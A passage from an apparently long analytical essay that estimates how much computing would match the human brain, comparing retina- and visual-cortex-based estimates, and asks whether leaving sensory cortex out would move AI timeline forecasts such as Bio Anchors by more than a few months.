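The scaling from one cell to a million is very uncertain, though. One of the networks needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to predict a single cell, but most of that is for processing the image, and the network can reuse the result for many cells. Predicting 2,500 cells takes only about 12% more computing than predicting one, so the computing per cell falls to about 10⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith used the lower figure but wasn't sure how many cells to assume. If he had assumed about ten, as in a typical experiment, his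 estimate for the retina would have been about 200 times higher.

Predicting every spike may also be much harder than doing the retina's job. The network that needs 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s processes a black-and-white patch of 50 by 50 pixels. With about half that computing, an image classifier can identify the main object in each of ten larger colour pictures a second, a task that includes detecting edges. This makes it hard to believe that the retina needs 10¹³ FLOP/s, even if Moravec's figure is too low.

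### Is the retina typical of the brain?

Bostrom argued that the retina should, if anything, be less redundant than the cortex, because finding edges is a more basic task than higher thought, and evolution and learning have presumably optimised it more. If a cortical neuron does less useful work than a retinal one, replacing it takes less computing, so scaling up from the retina overestimates the computing needed for the whole brain. Moravec similarly thought that the retina might do more computation for its size than average brain tissue because vision is so important.

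There are also reasons to expect the opposite. The retina probably changes less with experience than the cortex does, a difference Carlsmith considers especially important because learning also takes computing. Retinal cells also have fewer connections than cortical cells, and signals mostly pass through the retina in one direction, while cortical areas send signals back and forth. Bostrom's argument is plausible, but it concerns only redundancy and doesn't establish how big the effect is.

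Several retina specialists were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina. One of them, Markus Meister, told Carlsmith that the retina is not particularly simple compared with other neural circuits, and that it probably has about a hundred cell types.

### From visual cortex to image classifiers

Starting from visual cortex avoids some of these problems, because visual cortex learns and has feedback like the rest of the cortex. It is usually compared with neural networks that classify images. In a standard test called ImageNet, these networks assign photographs to 1,000 categories, including many breeds of dog. The networks resemble visual cortex in some ways. Their early layers develop detectors for edges at particular angles, as V1 does, and their internal activity predicts the responses of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex better than older models could.

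*Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, a forum post, compares V1 with CoAtNet-7, an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2021. It takes V1 to have 280 million neurons, or about 0.3% of the brain's 86 billion, so the whole brain is about 307 times as large. CoAtNet-7 uses 2.6 × 10¹² FLOP per image, and the post assumes ten images a second:

307 × 2.6 × 10¹² × 10 ≈ 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

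The figure for the network is correct. *CoAtNet* (Dai, Liu et al., 2021) reports 2.586 × 10¹² FLOP for a 512 by 512 pixel image and 90.88% accuracy on ImageNet. The resulting whole-brain estimate falls well within the mechanistic range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, but several of the choices behind it could easily have been different.

The estimate depends partly on the choice of network. CoAtNet-4, a smaller model from the same family, scores 89.11% with a seventh of the computing, so accepting a score less than two percentage points lower cuts the whole-brain estimate sevenfold. Carlsmith used a much smaller classifier, EfficientNet-B2, which needs only about 10⁹ FLOP per image. Its top five guesses include the right answer about 95% of the time, roughly as often as those of a person who took the same test. Using EfficientNet-B2 in the forum calculation lowers the estimate to 3 × 10¹² FLOP/s.

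The number of neurons in V1 is also uncertain. The usual figure for humans comes from a 1995 estimate, and newer counts in chimpanzees suggest it may be too low. One count was 675 million neurons for a chimpanzee's entire V1, and another was 737 million for one hemisphere alone. Carlsmith allows for up to 3 billion in humans. If V1 has ten times as many neurons as the post assumes, each one accounts for a tenth as much computing, and the estimate for the whole brain falls to 8 × 10¹⁴.

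These estimates also depend on the frame rate. Vision scientists broadly agree that people can recognise about ten images a second, although choosing an ImageNet label takes a person much longer. Moravec used the same rate for the retina because people can't tell separate frames apart any faster, but he acknowledged that they can still notice flicker at up to about 50 flashes a second. Using 50 would raise all of these estimates fivefold. According to *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014), neurons in inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, typically respond 70 to 100 milliseconds after a picture appears. This delay doesn't determine the frame rate, because V1 can start on the next picture while later areas are still working on the last one.

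Image resolution, which the post also lists as a problem, is less serious than it looks. The eye has 120 million rods and the network receives only about a quarter of a million pixels, but the retina compresses the image before it reaches the cortex, and the optic nerve has only about a million fibres. A 512 by 512 colour image contains nearly 800,000 numbers, which is close to the number of fibres.

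### Does an image classifier do what V1 does?

A more basic problem is that V1 and CoAtNet-7 don't do the same job. The post compares the classifier with V1 alone, which attributes to V1 work that later visual areas do. Carlsmith guesses that the whole visual cortex has 1 to 10 billion neurons. With that range as the denominator, the post's calculation gives 2 × 10¹⁴ to 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

On the other hand, V1 does a lot that has nothing to do with naming objects. In mice, its activity reflects how the animal is moving and where it thinks it is in a maze, even when the visual scene stays the same. In people, V1 can fill in missing parts of an apparent movement. When Cadena and colleagues recorded from 307 neurons in monkeys' V1, the displayed picture explained more than 15% of the variation in firing in only about half of them, and an average of about 28% in that half. The post's author recognised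 much of this and concluded that the classifier doesn't really cover what the region does, since visual cortex also has to combine the blurred fragments from successive eye movements and follow changes over time.

Carlsmith tries to correct for both problems. He starts with EfficientNet-B2 running ten times a second, which takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. He then guesses how much of the visual cortex's capacity goes to this kind of classification, and how much more computing a network would need to match people fully:

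| Share of visual cortex used | Extra computing needed | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 times | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| 1% | 100 times | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ |
| 0.3% (1% of V1) | 1,000 times | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

The extra computing is partly for larger images and partly because classifiers of the time did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of photograph. One network that handled such photographs better used about 100 times as much computing as EfficientNet-B2. Carlsmith says he pulled the factor of 1,000 "out of thin air", and he is even less comfortable with the percentages. He compares them to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates, and it isn't clear that this question has an answer.

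Bigger networks don't seem to remove this difficulty. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 image classifiers and compared them with primates. With more training compute, the networks' pattern of mistakes kept getting closer to that of primates, and the fitted curve approaches a perfect match. But their ability to predict neurons' activity levelled off at 0.48, where 1 is the best possible score. The networks can therefore become better substitutes for human object recognition without becoming much better models of visual cortex. Even the improvement in behaviour is slow, since halving the remaining mismatch on the fitted curve takes about 100,000 times as much training compute.

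Carlsmith gives the functional method less weight than the mechanistic one. He doesn't know how much computing would fully reproduce what these regions do, what else the visual cortex is doing, or how far the retina resembles the rest of the brain. He takes the visual cortex estimates as weak evidence that the mechanistic range isn't far too low, because only fairly extreme assumptions push them well above 10¹⁷. His preferred figure of 10¹⁵, which *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) still uses, comes mainly from the mechanistic method. But Carlsmith thinks the functional method is especially relevant to forecasting how much computing the first human-level systems will use, because it starts from programs that people have managed to write.

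### The uniform-price assumption

All these estimates take the computation needed to match visual tissue and scale it up to the whole brain. Moravec does this explicitly in *Ripples and Puddles*, writing that most of the brain remains mysterious but all its neurons seem to do about as much work as those in the visual system.

The forum post applies V1's compute per neuron to the whole brain, so about 80% of its 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is for the cerebellum. But the cerebellum's granule cells probably take much less compute to replace than V1's neurons. Counting only the neurons of the cortex lowers the estimate to about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

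The assumption matters even more for the exclusion argument, which needs to know how much of the computing goes to sensory cortex. Let *t* be sensory cortex's share of the brain's tissue. Let *r* be the computing needed to replace a unit of other tissue, divided by the computing needed to replace a unit of sensory tissue. Sensory cortex's share of the computing, *s*, is then:

s = t / (t + (1 − t) × r)

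The two shares are equal only if *r* is 1. Suppose, purely for illustration, that sensory cortex is a quarter of the tissue and that we somehow know the correct total for the whole brain:

| *r* | Computing for sensory cortex | Computing left after subtracting it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (other tissue is cheaper) | 77% | 23% |
| 1 (same price) | 25% | 75% |
| 10 (other tissue is dearer) | 3% | 97% |

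The problem is worse with the functional method, because it doesn't give the correct total. It measures how much computation sensory tissue needs and applies the same figure to an equal amount of tissue anywhere else in the brain. Suppose it gives 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Subtracting a quarter leaves 7.5 × 10¹³, but the remaining tissue would really need 7.5 × 10¹² if *r* is 0.1, or 7.5 × 10¹⁴ if *r* is 10. The subtraction removes the only tissue whose needs anyone tried to measure, and it changes the estimate by only about an eighth of an order of magnitude. Applying the sensory figure to the remaining tissue makes the estimate wrong by a full order of magnitude in either direction.

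Bostrom's argument about redundancy suggests that *r* is below 1. If low-level work such as edge detection is better optimised than higher thought, V1 should do more useful work per neuron than association cortex. That would fit Moravec's view that reasoning takes little computation. Neurons are also packed more densely in V1 than elsewhere in the cortex, up to about 3.5 times as densely in chimpanzees, so a cubic centimetre of V1 might take more computing to replace even if every neuron needed the same amount. The main reasons for thinking that cortex needs more computing than the retina are that it learns and receives feedback. Visual cortex does both, so these give little reason to think that the rest of the cortex needs more computing than visual cortex.

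Testing this would require a functional estimate that starts from reasoning, and Moravec offered one based on chess. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had special-purpose chips that did the work of a 3 million MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and took this as support for scaling up from the retina. But he had no separate evidence for that fraction. If Deep Blue had won with a tenth of the computing power, a three-hundredth would have sounded just as reasonable, since the brain didn't evolve to play chess.

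Language gives another comparison. The engineer Eric Drexler estimated in 2019 that Google's translation system used about 10¹¹ FLOP/s to translate a sentence every second. He assumed that 1% of the brain does this work, which gives 10¹³ FLOP/s for the whole brain. For a speech-recognition system, he used 10⁹ FLOP/s and 0.1% of the brain, which gives 10¹². If these figures are right, translation takes ten times as much computation per unit of brain as speech recognition, the opposite of what Bostrom's argument would suggest. But the percentages are guesses, and changing either by a factor of ten could remove the difference.

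## How far would leaving out sensory cortex lower the estimate, and would a forecast move?

To get a number out of the exclusion argument, you need to know how much of the cortex is sensory. Van Essen (2003), in *Organization of Visual Areas in Macaque and Human Cerebral Cortex*, gives these shares of the cortex's surface:

| Main function | Human | Macaque monkey |
|---|---|---|
| Sight | 27% | 52% |
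| Hearing | 8% | 3% |
| Touch | 7% | 10% |
| Movement | 7% | 8% |
| Smell | not listed | 1% |
| Everything else | 51% | 25% |

Sight, hearing and touch therefore take up 42% of human cortex and 65% of macaque cortex. Other published macaque figures are similar. For example, *Why Is There So Much More Research on Vision* gives 54% for sight, 11% for touch and 3% for hearing.

Vision takes up about half as large a share of the cortex in humans as in macaques, but human visual cortex is still about five times as large. Van Essen's human hemisphere has a surface of 950 square centimetres, of which about 260 are visual. A macaque hemisphere has about 99 square centimetres, according to *Cortical adaptation of the night monkey to a nocturnal niche environment*, and about 50 of those are visual. The rest of human cortex is about fifteen times as large as the macaque's. This mildly supports leaving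 sensory cortex out of the estimate, since macaques don't do mathematics and most of the cortex that people have and macaques lack isn't visual, although the visual part also grew a lot.

The human figures are less precise than they look in the table. Van Essen drew the map on the right hemisphere of one person's brain, using imaging results from several other studies, and described the assignments as provisional. Neighbouring regions also blend into each other, and even a well-defined area such as V1 can be twice as large in one person as in another.

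In *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes uses 18% for human visual cortex. That looks low, since it is two-thirds of Van Essen's figure and just below the 20% to 30% range in *Connectivity reveals homology between the visual systems*. He could defend it by counting fewer areas as visual, since it isn't obvious which areas should count.

### Where does sensory cortex end?

The narrowest definition of visual cortex would include only V1, which is 2.2% of human cortex. Few people would use that definition, because the areas that follow V1 also respond to edges, colours and movement. The functions of areas become harder to identify further along the visual pathway.

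Van Essen's 27% includes a large strip of the parietal lobe, towards the top and back of the head. This strip becomes active when people shift their attention, move their eyes to a target or work out where things are. A system that does geometry might need some of these abilities even if it never processes an image. The macaque's 52% also depends on which areas are counted as visual. It follows a 1991 scheme that included two areas in the frontal lobe and regions that respond to several senses.

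Sereno, Sood and Huang (2022), in *Topological Maps and Brain Computations From Low to High*, used a more uniform test. They looked for areas that contain a map, where neighbouring points on the cortex respond to neighbouring points in the visual field, neighbouring pitches or neighbouring parts of the body. They scanned people's brains as they watched a wedge rotate around a screen, listened to sounds sweep up and down in pitch, or moved one body part after another from face to foot. In an area with a map, activity travels across the cortex in step with the stimulus. The team found 117 such areas in each hemisphere (57 for sight, 34 for hearing, 20 for touch and 6 for movement), which together cover 47% of the cortex.

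Van Essen's figures for the same four functions add up to 49%, so the two methods agree closely on the total, but they agree less well on the location. Sereno and colleagues found visual and auditory maps in parts of the prefrontal cortex, which most neuroscientists associate with planning and working memory. They also found an auditory map in area 45, part of a region important for language. It would be odd to remove these areas from a machine meant to reason in text. A map shows that an area receives sensory information in an orderly way, but the area may use that information for something more abstract. Sereno and colleagues object to the common intuition that cortex with maps can't support higher thought.

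A share of 42% or 47% is therefore better read as an upper estimate of the cortex that a text-only system might do without.

### Area, volume, neurons or energy?

All the shares so far are shares of surface area, which is what brain imaging measures most easily. Nobody thinks computing depends on area as such. V1 has the clearest borders of any visual area, so it gives the best idea of how much the unit matters:

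| Unit | V1's share |
|---|---|
| Surface of the cortex | 2.2% |
| Volume of the grey matter | 1.5% |
| Neurons in the cortex | 1.8% |
| Volume of the whole brain | 1% |
| Power used by the whole brain | 0.9% |
| Neurons in the whole brain | 0.3% |

The grey-matter figure comes from *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many*. The last three rows come from rough numbers in *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, which puts V1's power use at 0.18 watts. Both neuron rows use the old count of 280 million neurons in V1. If the true number is closer to 3 billion, the most Carlsmith allows for, V1 has 19% of the cortex's neurons.

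A region's share of the cortex can differ between area and volume because the cortex isn't equally thick everywhere. In macaques, V1 is 11.7% of the cortex by area but 10.3% by volume. In night monkeys, it is 18.8% by area and 15.3% by volume.

Counting neurons raises the visual share, because they are packed more tightly at the back of the cortex than at the front. *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* describes a zone of occipital cortex, including V1 and the visual areas around it, that makes up 22.9% of the grey matter by volume. If that zone had twice as many neurons per cubic centimetre as the rest (an illustrative figure), it would have 37% of the cortex's neurons. Carlsmith's guess of 1 to 10 billion neurons for the whole visual cortex helps even less, since it allows any share from 6% to 63%.

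The mechanistic method is based mostly on synapse counts, so the best measure for it would be the share of synapses that are in sensory cortex. Where neurons are sparse, each one has more room around it for dendrites and synapses, so the share by synapses is probably closer to the share by volume than to the share by neurons. That would put it close to the figures by area.

The whole-brain neuron count is the measure to avoid, because about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum and only about 16 billion are in the cortex. Leaving out 42% of the cortex's neurons would lower the total by less than 7 billion, or about 8%. A forecaster who still counts neurons could lower it by 80% by leaving out the cerebellum, which some people live without. Byrnes puts the cerebellum's share of the brain's neurons too low, at half, but adds that its share of the synapses is smaller.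 He thinks it exists mainly to compensate for how slowly neurons pass signals along, a problem computer chips don't have.

### The subtraction

Suppose that the rest of the brain needs as much computing per unit of tissue as sensory cortex does, an assumption that could easily be wrong. Carlsmith's preferred estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s then falls as follows:

| Share removed | Roughly what it covers | What is left, FLOP/s | Change in orders of magnitude |
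|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Sight, at the low end of published figures | 8 × 10¹⁴ | 0.10 |
| 35% | Sight and hearing, by Van Essen's figures | 6.5 × 10¹⁴ | 0.19 |
| 50% | Sight, hearing, touch and movement | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 0.30 |

If anything, the table overstates the reduction, because its shares are of the cortex alone, while the estimate covers the whole brain.

Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Removing half of the brain lowers this to 5 × 10¹² to 5 × 10¹⁶, which is almost the same range. Lowering the estimate by one order of magnitude would require removing 90% of the brain. Correcting Byrnes's 18% to 27% changes the result by about 0.05 of an order of magnitude, so it hardly matters which figure is right.

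Ordinary revisions to the inputs can change the estimate much more than leaving out sensory cortex would. Carlsmith says the average firing rate might be closer to 10 spikes a second than to the 0.1 to 1 he used. That would raise the top of his range by an order of magnitude, while removing half of the brain would lower it by only 0.3 orders of magnitude. He was also surprised by how wrong some widely cited facts about the brain had been. For example, neuroscientists used to think there were ten glia for every neuron, but better counts found about one.

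Byrnes estimates a similar reduction without analyzing the anatomy. He thinks leaving out the processing an artificial general intelligence wouldn't need would lower the estimate by "a factor of 2 or something", not by orders of magnitude. His example is smell, which takes up only 1% of macaque cortex, so he must have had much more than smell in mind, but he doesn't say whether that included sight. He expects another, larger reduction, though he can't say how large, because evolution had almost no time to adapt the brain to science.

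That second saving might be large. In 2018 Paul Christiano thought it conceivable that a brain no more capable than a crow's could be far better than people at science if it were designed for science. He compared this to chess, which a program can play far better than any person with much less than an insect's brain. Byrnes checked the chess claim and found it plausible. He guessed that a superhuman chess network needs fewer than 50 million adjustable numbers, while a honeybee has about a billion synapses. As Christiano acknowledged, human brains are surely better suited to science than to chess, though nobody knows how much better. But this possible saving has little to do with leaving out the senses, since a crow's brain also has to handle vision.

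### From a brain to a date

A change that looks small in orders of magnitude might still matter to a forecaster if it moved the date. The forecast to test this on is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020), usually called Bio Anchors. Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* explains how it works for non-technical readers.

Cotra wanted to know when someone could afford to train a system that automates the work of advancing science and technology. She started with Carlsmith's estimate for the brain and assumed that the system would need to be about ten times as large, in case artificial networks are less efficient than brains. If the brain's figure is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the system's is about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

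The next step was to turn this running requirement into a training requirement, which is roughly the computation for one attempt at a task multiplied by the number of attempts a network needs to learn it. Each attempt takes more computation if the network is larger or the task is longer. A person takes about a second to classify a picture and months to write a scientific paper, so a million attempts at the paper would take vastly more computation than a million attempts at the picture.

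Whether long tasks can be split into short ones therefore matters a lot. If a network can learn to write a good next sentence, it may be able to write an essay by doing that repeatedly, without training on whole essays. Cotra calculated requirements for tasks lasting from seconds to years. According to Karnofsky, the technical reviewers found this the most contentious part of the report.

She used several other starting points, or "anchors", and gave each a weight. One was the computation that all animals did over the course of evolution. Nematode worms did nearly all of it.

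Then she projected how much computing developers could use in each future year. Chips would get cheaper, companies would spend more, and better algorithms would get more out of each operation. Multiplying these three gains gives the growth in effective compute. The forecast date is the year in which effective compute reaches the requirement. Cotra estimated a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

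The number of attempts is far more uncertain than anything to do with sensory cortex. Byrnes notes that raising a newborn to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as one year of that engineer's work. Karnofsky's equivalent ratio for AI is several hundred million to one. The two ratios differ by about seven orders of magnitude, and Byrnes has no good explanation for the gap. One theory, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is that a brain of our size would ideally go on learning for millions of years, but people die first. Byrnes doubts that this explains most of the gap.

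### What went wrong with Bio Anchors

By early 2026, a date in the 2050s no longer looked plausible. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published that February, the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast and concluded that Cotra had got most of the difficult things right. AI improved mainly through increases in effective compute, and companies built the giant data centres her projections required. But she was wrong about how fast effective compute would grow.

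Alexander relied on a 2025 comparison by John Crox, who checked the assumptions of Cotra and of Tom Davidson against data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing. Davidson had published an updated version of Bio Anchors in 2023. These are the yearly growth multiples:

| | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used in training | about 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Algorithms | 1.3 | 3.0 |
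| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

(The 2.8 is 3.6 divided by 1.3, and 3.6 appears twice by coincidence.) On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the difference between the two totals. Most of the rest comes from training runs getting longer, which Cotra and Davidson hadn't included.

Cotra based her figure for algorithms mainly on one study of image classifiers. Between 2012 and 2019, researchers cut the computing needed to match a classifier called AlexNet by a factor of 44. That is a halving about every 16 months, or efficiency growing by a factor of 1.7 a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate, a factor of 1.3 a year or a halving about every 32 months, partly because people find it easier to optimise for a narrow benchmark than for a system that can transform the economy.

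Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. By 2019, matching AlexNet was easy and researchers had already found most of the big improvements, while much more remained to be found at the frontier. Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on this part of the model.

Cotra assumed slower algorithmic progress partly because she thought a transformative system might need separate advances in vision, language and motor control. A text-only system wouldn't need the advances in vision or motor control. If she was right, leaving out perception could bring the forecast date forward by speeding up progress, as well as by shrinking the model. The faster progress could matter more, because it compounds every year, while a smaller model reduces the computing needed only once. But algorithms improved much faster than she expected anyway, so it isn't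 clear how much the separate problems were holding progress back.

Cotra also estimated that machine learning was about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, give or take one. She based this on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander repeats a criticism from a commenter, David Schneider-Joseph, that most of these comparisons had little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. Removing half of the brain would lower the hardware estimate by about 0.3 orders of magnitude, which is less than a third of the uncertainty Cotra allowed in either direction.

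### How many months would it save?

If effective compute grows *g*-fold each year, and the training requirement falls by a factor of *c*, the forecast date moves forward by:

12 × log *c* / log *g* months

Halving the requirement makes *c* equal to 2. The date then comes about 3.5 months earlier at the growth Epoch measured, 10.7-fold a year, and about 6.5 months earlier at the 3.6-fold a year Cotra and Davidson assumed.

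Halving the size of the model might do more than halve the training requirement, though. A smaller model needs less computation for each example, and it may also need fewer examples. If the number of examples rises in proportion to the model's size, training compute rises with the square of the size, so a model half as large needs only a quarter of the training compute. The savings in months for all three shares are:

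| Share removed | Compute proportional to size: 10.7-fold growth | Same, 3.6-fold growth | Compute proportional to size squared: 10.7-fold growth | Same, 3.6-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| 35% | 2.2 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 8.1 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 13.0 |

In the table, the forecast moves by at most thirteen months, and only if we assume the largest share for sensory cortex, the steeper rule for training and a growth rate that turned out to be much too low.

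Getting the growth rate wrong moved the forecast far more than leaving out sensory cortex would. Alexander puts the gap that Bio Anchors had to cover at about twelve orders of magnitude, which takes almost 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and less than 12 at 10.7-fold. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, the date moved by a similar amount, from 2043 to 2030. Uncertainty about the brain itself also matters more than leaving out sensory cortex. Even with the gentler rule for training, moving from the bottom of Carlsmith's range to the top delays the date by about four years at the faster growth rate and seven at the slower one.

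Leaving out sensory cortex would bring the forecast date forward by more if growth slowed before the requirement was met. Companies can't increase their spending several-fold every year forever, and Cotra's projections had them eventually spending a trillion dollars or more on a single model. If spending, chip prices and the length of training runs all stopped changing, and only algorithms kept improving, at three times a year, halving the requirement would bring the date forward by 7.6 months. If algorithms improved at only 1.3 times a year, it would bring the date forward by more than two and a half years.

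If a system needs perception to learn but not afterwards, the forecast date may not move. Each copy would still need less compute, so the same chips could run up to twice as many.

A factor of two can also matter when an estimate is close to a fixed limit. Byrnes's upper bound of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is slightly more than his gaming card can do, and the card could easily handle half of that. However, his revised bound for memory was 100 gigabytes, and half of that is still twice what the card can hold.

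### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher best known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, rejected the whole method. According to Alexander, he didn't trust the anchors and expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. Extrapolating steady improvements wouldn't have captured the difference between 1900, when nobody could build an aeroplane, and 1920, when people could. He also thought the forecast was too late. If existing methods weren't going to work until the 2050s, researchers would have decades to look for better ones and would probably find one.

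Alexander replies that no such change had happened by February 2026, and that progress had stayed smooth and measurable, much as Cotra had bet it would. He counts one exception since her report, around 2024, when developers found that models do better if they use more computing while working on an answer. He considers this too small to be what Yudkowsky had in mind, though someone on Yudkowsky's side could reasonably say that a model based on training compute would miss just this sort of change. Alexander also grants that Yudkowsky was right about the direction. Yudkowsky had argued that AI would arrive before 2050, either because existing methods worked quickly or because someone found new ones, and the first seems to have happened.

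Alexander's defence of the anchors is weaker. He says the extreme ones cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain doing tasks that take hours to days, barely changes the result. He admits this may have been luck. The small change also doesn't show that the brain was the right place to start, because when a forecast has to cover twelve orders of magnitude, a tenfold error about the brain can shift it by only a year or two.

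Yudkowsky takes an extreme view of how little hardware is needed. In an exchange that Byrnes quotes, he said that a superintelligence could probably write a program with human-level intelligence for a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, and that human programmers might eventually manage it on a home computer from 1995. If that is even roughly right, the brain uses so much more than the minimum that it makes no difference whether you count all of it or half. Byrnes mentions that someone objected to the claim about the 286 because processing video in real time takes at least a few operations for every pixel of every frame, which is more than the chip can do. Byrnes himself doubted that 16 megabytes, the most memory the chip can address, would hold enough knowledge about the world. A text-only system would avoid the video objection but would still have to fit its knowledge into 16 megabytes.

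## What are the arguments for and against leaving sensory cortex out?

If all brain tissue needs the same amount of computing, leaving out sensory cortex lowers the estimate by about a factor of two. If Moravec's explanation of why machine vision was so difficult is right, the estimate falls further, because sensory tissue does more computing than any other part of the brain.

### Old perception, recent reasoning

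By 1965 computers could prove theorems in logic and geometry, solve calculus problems and play good games of checkers. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to computers like these. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes the results as a shock, because the reasoning programs worked about as well and as fast as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table and often failed completely.

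Moravec's explanation is that our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so evolution organised large parts of the brain efficiently for those tasks. The reasoning used in chess is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and the parts of the brain that do it are badly organised. People don't notice how difficult seeing is because everyone can do it. He estimated that an average computer in 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas such as chess and theorem proving, and a million times worse at perceiving and acting in the real world.

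*Ripples and Puddles* compares calculation to small ripples on a deep, turbulent pool. People have to concentrate intensely to calm the pool before they can calculate, but a machine doesn't need the pool, since "ripples are safer in a shallow pan".

Suppose Moravec is right, and sensory cortex takes ten times as much computing to replace as the same amount of other tissue. Removing Van Essen's 42% would then remove 88% of the computing, by the formula given earlier. An estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would fall about eightfold, to 1.2 × 10¹⁴, whereas it would fall less than twofold if all tissue took the same amount of computing to replace.

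But the ratio of ten is only an illustration, and we can't get a real one from Moravec's comparison of programs. The reasoning programs worked from "small amounts of clear and correct information prepared by human beings", so people had already decided which facts mattered. Moravec notes that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles. He groups common sense and intuitive problem solving with perception, as abilities that need a lot of computation. A scientist choosing which experiment to run presumably relies heavily on common sense and intuition.

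Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* gives even less support to leaving sensory cortex out. He suggests that human thought gets its power from the old sensory and motor areas, and that these may have a million times the effective computing power of the conscious mind. In his account, a novice can get by on conscious reasoning, but a master draws on the older areas, sometimes by turning the problem into something the senses can handle. A mathematician who pictures a curve might be doing this. If experts do work this way, an estimate that excludes sensory cortex would leave out the hardware they use for their best work.

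The claim that the brain organises reasoning badly doesn't support leaving sensory cortex out of the estimate either. If so, engineers might save hardware by designing a better reasoner, but they could do that whether or not the machine can see.

### Elephants, whales and crows

The forum post *Are big brains for processing sensory input?* starts with the question of what the rest of an elephant's brain does, since elephants have bigger brains than people but aren't as smart. The post rules out powering the muscles, because a brain only has to send them signals. It also rules out protection against injury, because a thicker skull would take fewer resources than spare brain tissue. Finally, it rules out fine motor control, because a blue whale barely has limbs and so has very little use for it.

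The remaining explanation is that large animals have big brains because they can collect more sensory data and support the tissue needed to process it. If so, thinking may need only a small part of a human brain, and the post suggests it might be possible to trade some of our sensory resolution for more intelligence. One commenter pointed out that a machine would then need much less processing power than a human brain has, particularly if it worked on text.

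The post's main example was wrong, though. It placed the piriform cortex, which handles smell, in the cerebellum, and connected the elephant's excellent sense of smell with its giant cerebellum. Commenters pointed out the error, and the author admitted misreading "cerebrum" as "cerebellum". The comments also weaken the puzzle itself. According to a figure one commenter found, the elephant's brain is smaller than ours when counted by neurons outside the cerebellum, with about 6 billion compared with about 16 billion in a person.

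Arguing by elimination also works only if the list of possible answers is complete. Commenters suggested that whales need a good memory for where food is in a three-dimensional ocean, that elephants need precise control of their trunks, and that large animals face less pressure to keep their brains efficient. One commenter proposed a much better test, measuring the relative sizes of the parts of a whale's brain, but hadn't done it.

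Moravec had earlier taken the same big brains as a sign of intelligence. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* mentions that working elephants in India usually learn about 500 commands, and that elephants wearing bells have stuffed the bells with mud to steal bananas at night.

A commenter also asked whether blind people are more intelligent, as the post's theory seems to predict. The author conceded the point was a good one and guessed that a blind person's visual areas are used for the other senses rather than for thought.

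Paul Christiano's remark that a crow-level brain designed for science might outdo people avoids this problem, because it doesn't require one part of the brain to take over from another. *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* also quotes him as saying that AI systems not much more sophisticated than crows could do a significant part of people's intellectual work. He relies on the comparison with chess described earlier.

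But chess has fixed rules and a definite winner, and nobody knows how to score a research programme that way. Christiano himself said we are very uncertain how hard science is. Crows show that a small brain can do impressive things. Moravec wrote in a 1978 essay that they can recognise up to seven objects without counting, while people manage three or four. But crows also see, so their abilities are no reason to leave out vision.

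### Ten bits per second

The largest number anyone could cite for leaving sensory cortex out comes from *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024). It estimates that human senses take in about 10⁹ bits a second, while human behaviour produces about 10.

They measure behaviour by counting the distinguishable actions a person could have taken, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task, such as how hard a typist hits a key. A good typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits a second.

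Slow fingers don't seem to be the reason. In one competition, people inspect a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. One record holder inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, or 11.8 bits a second. People memorise a shuffled pack of cards at 18 bits a second at best, and read at 28 to 45.

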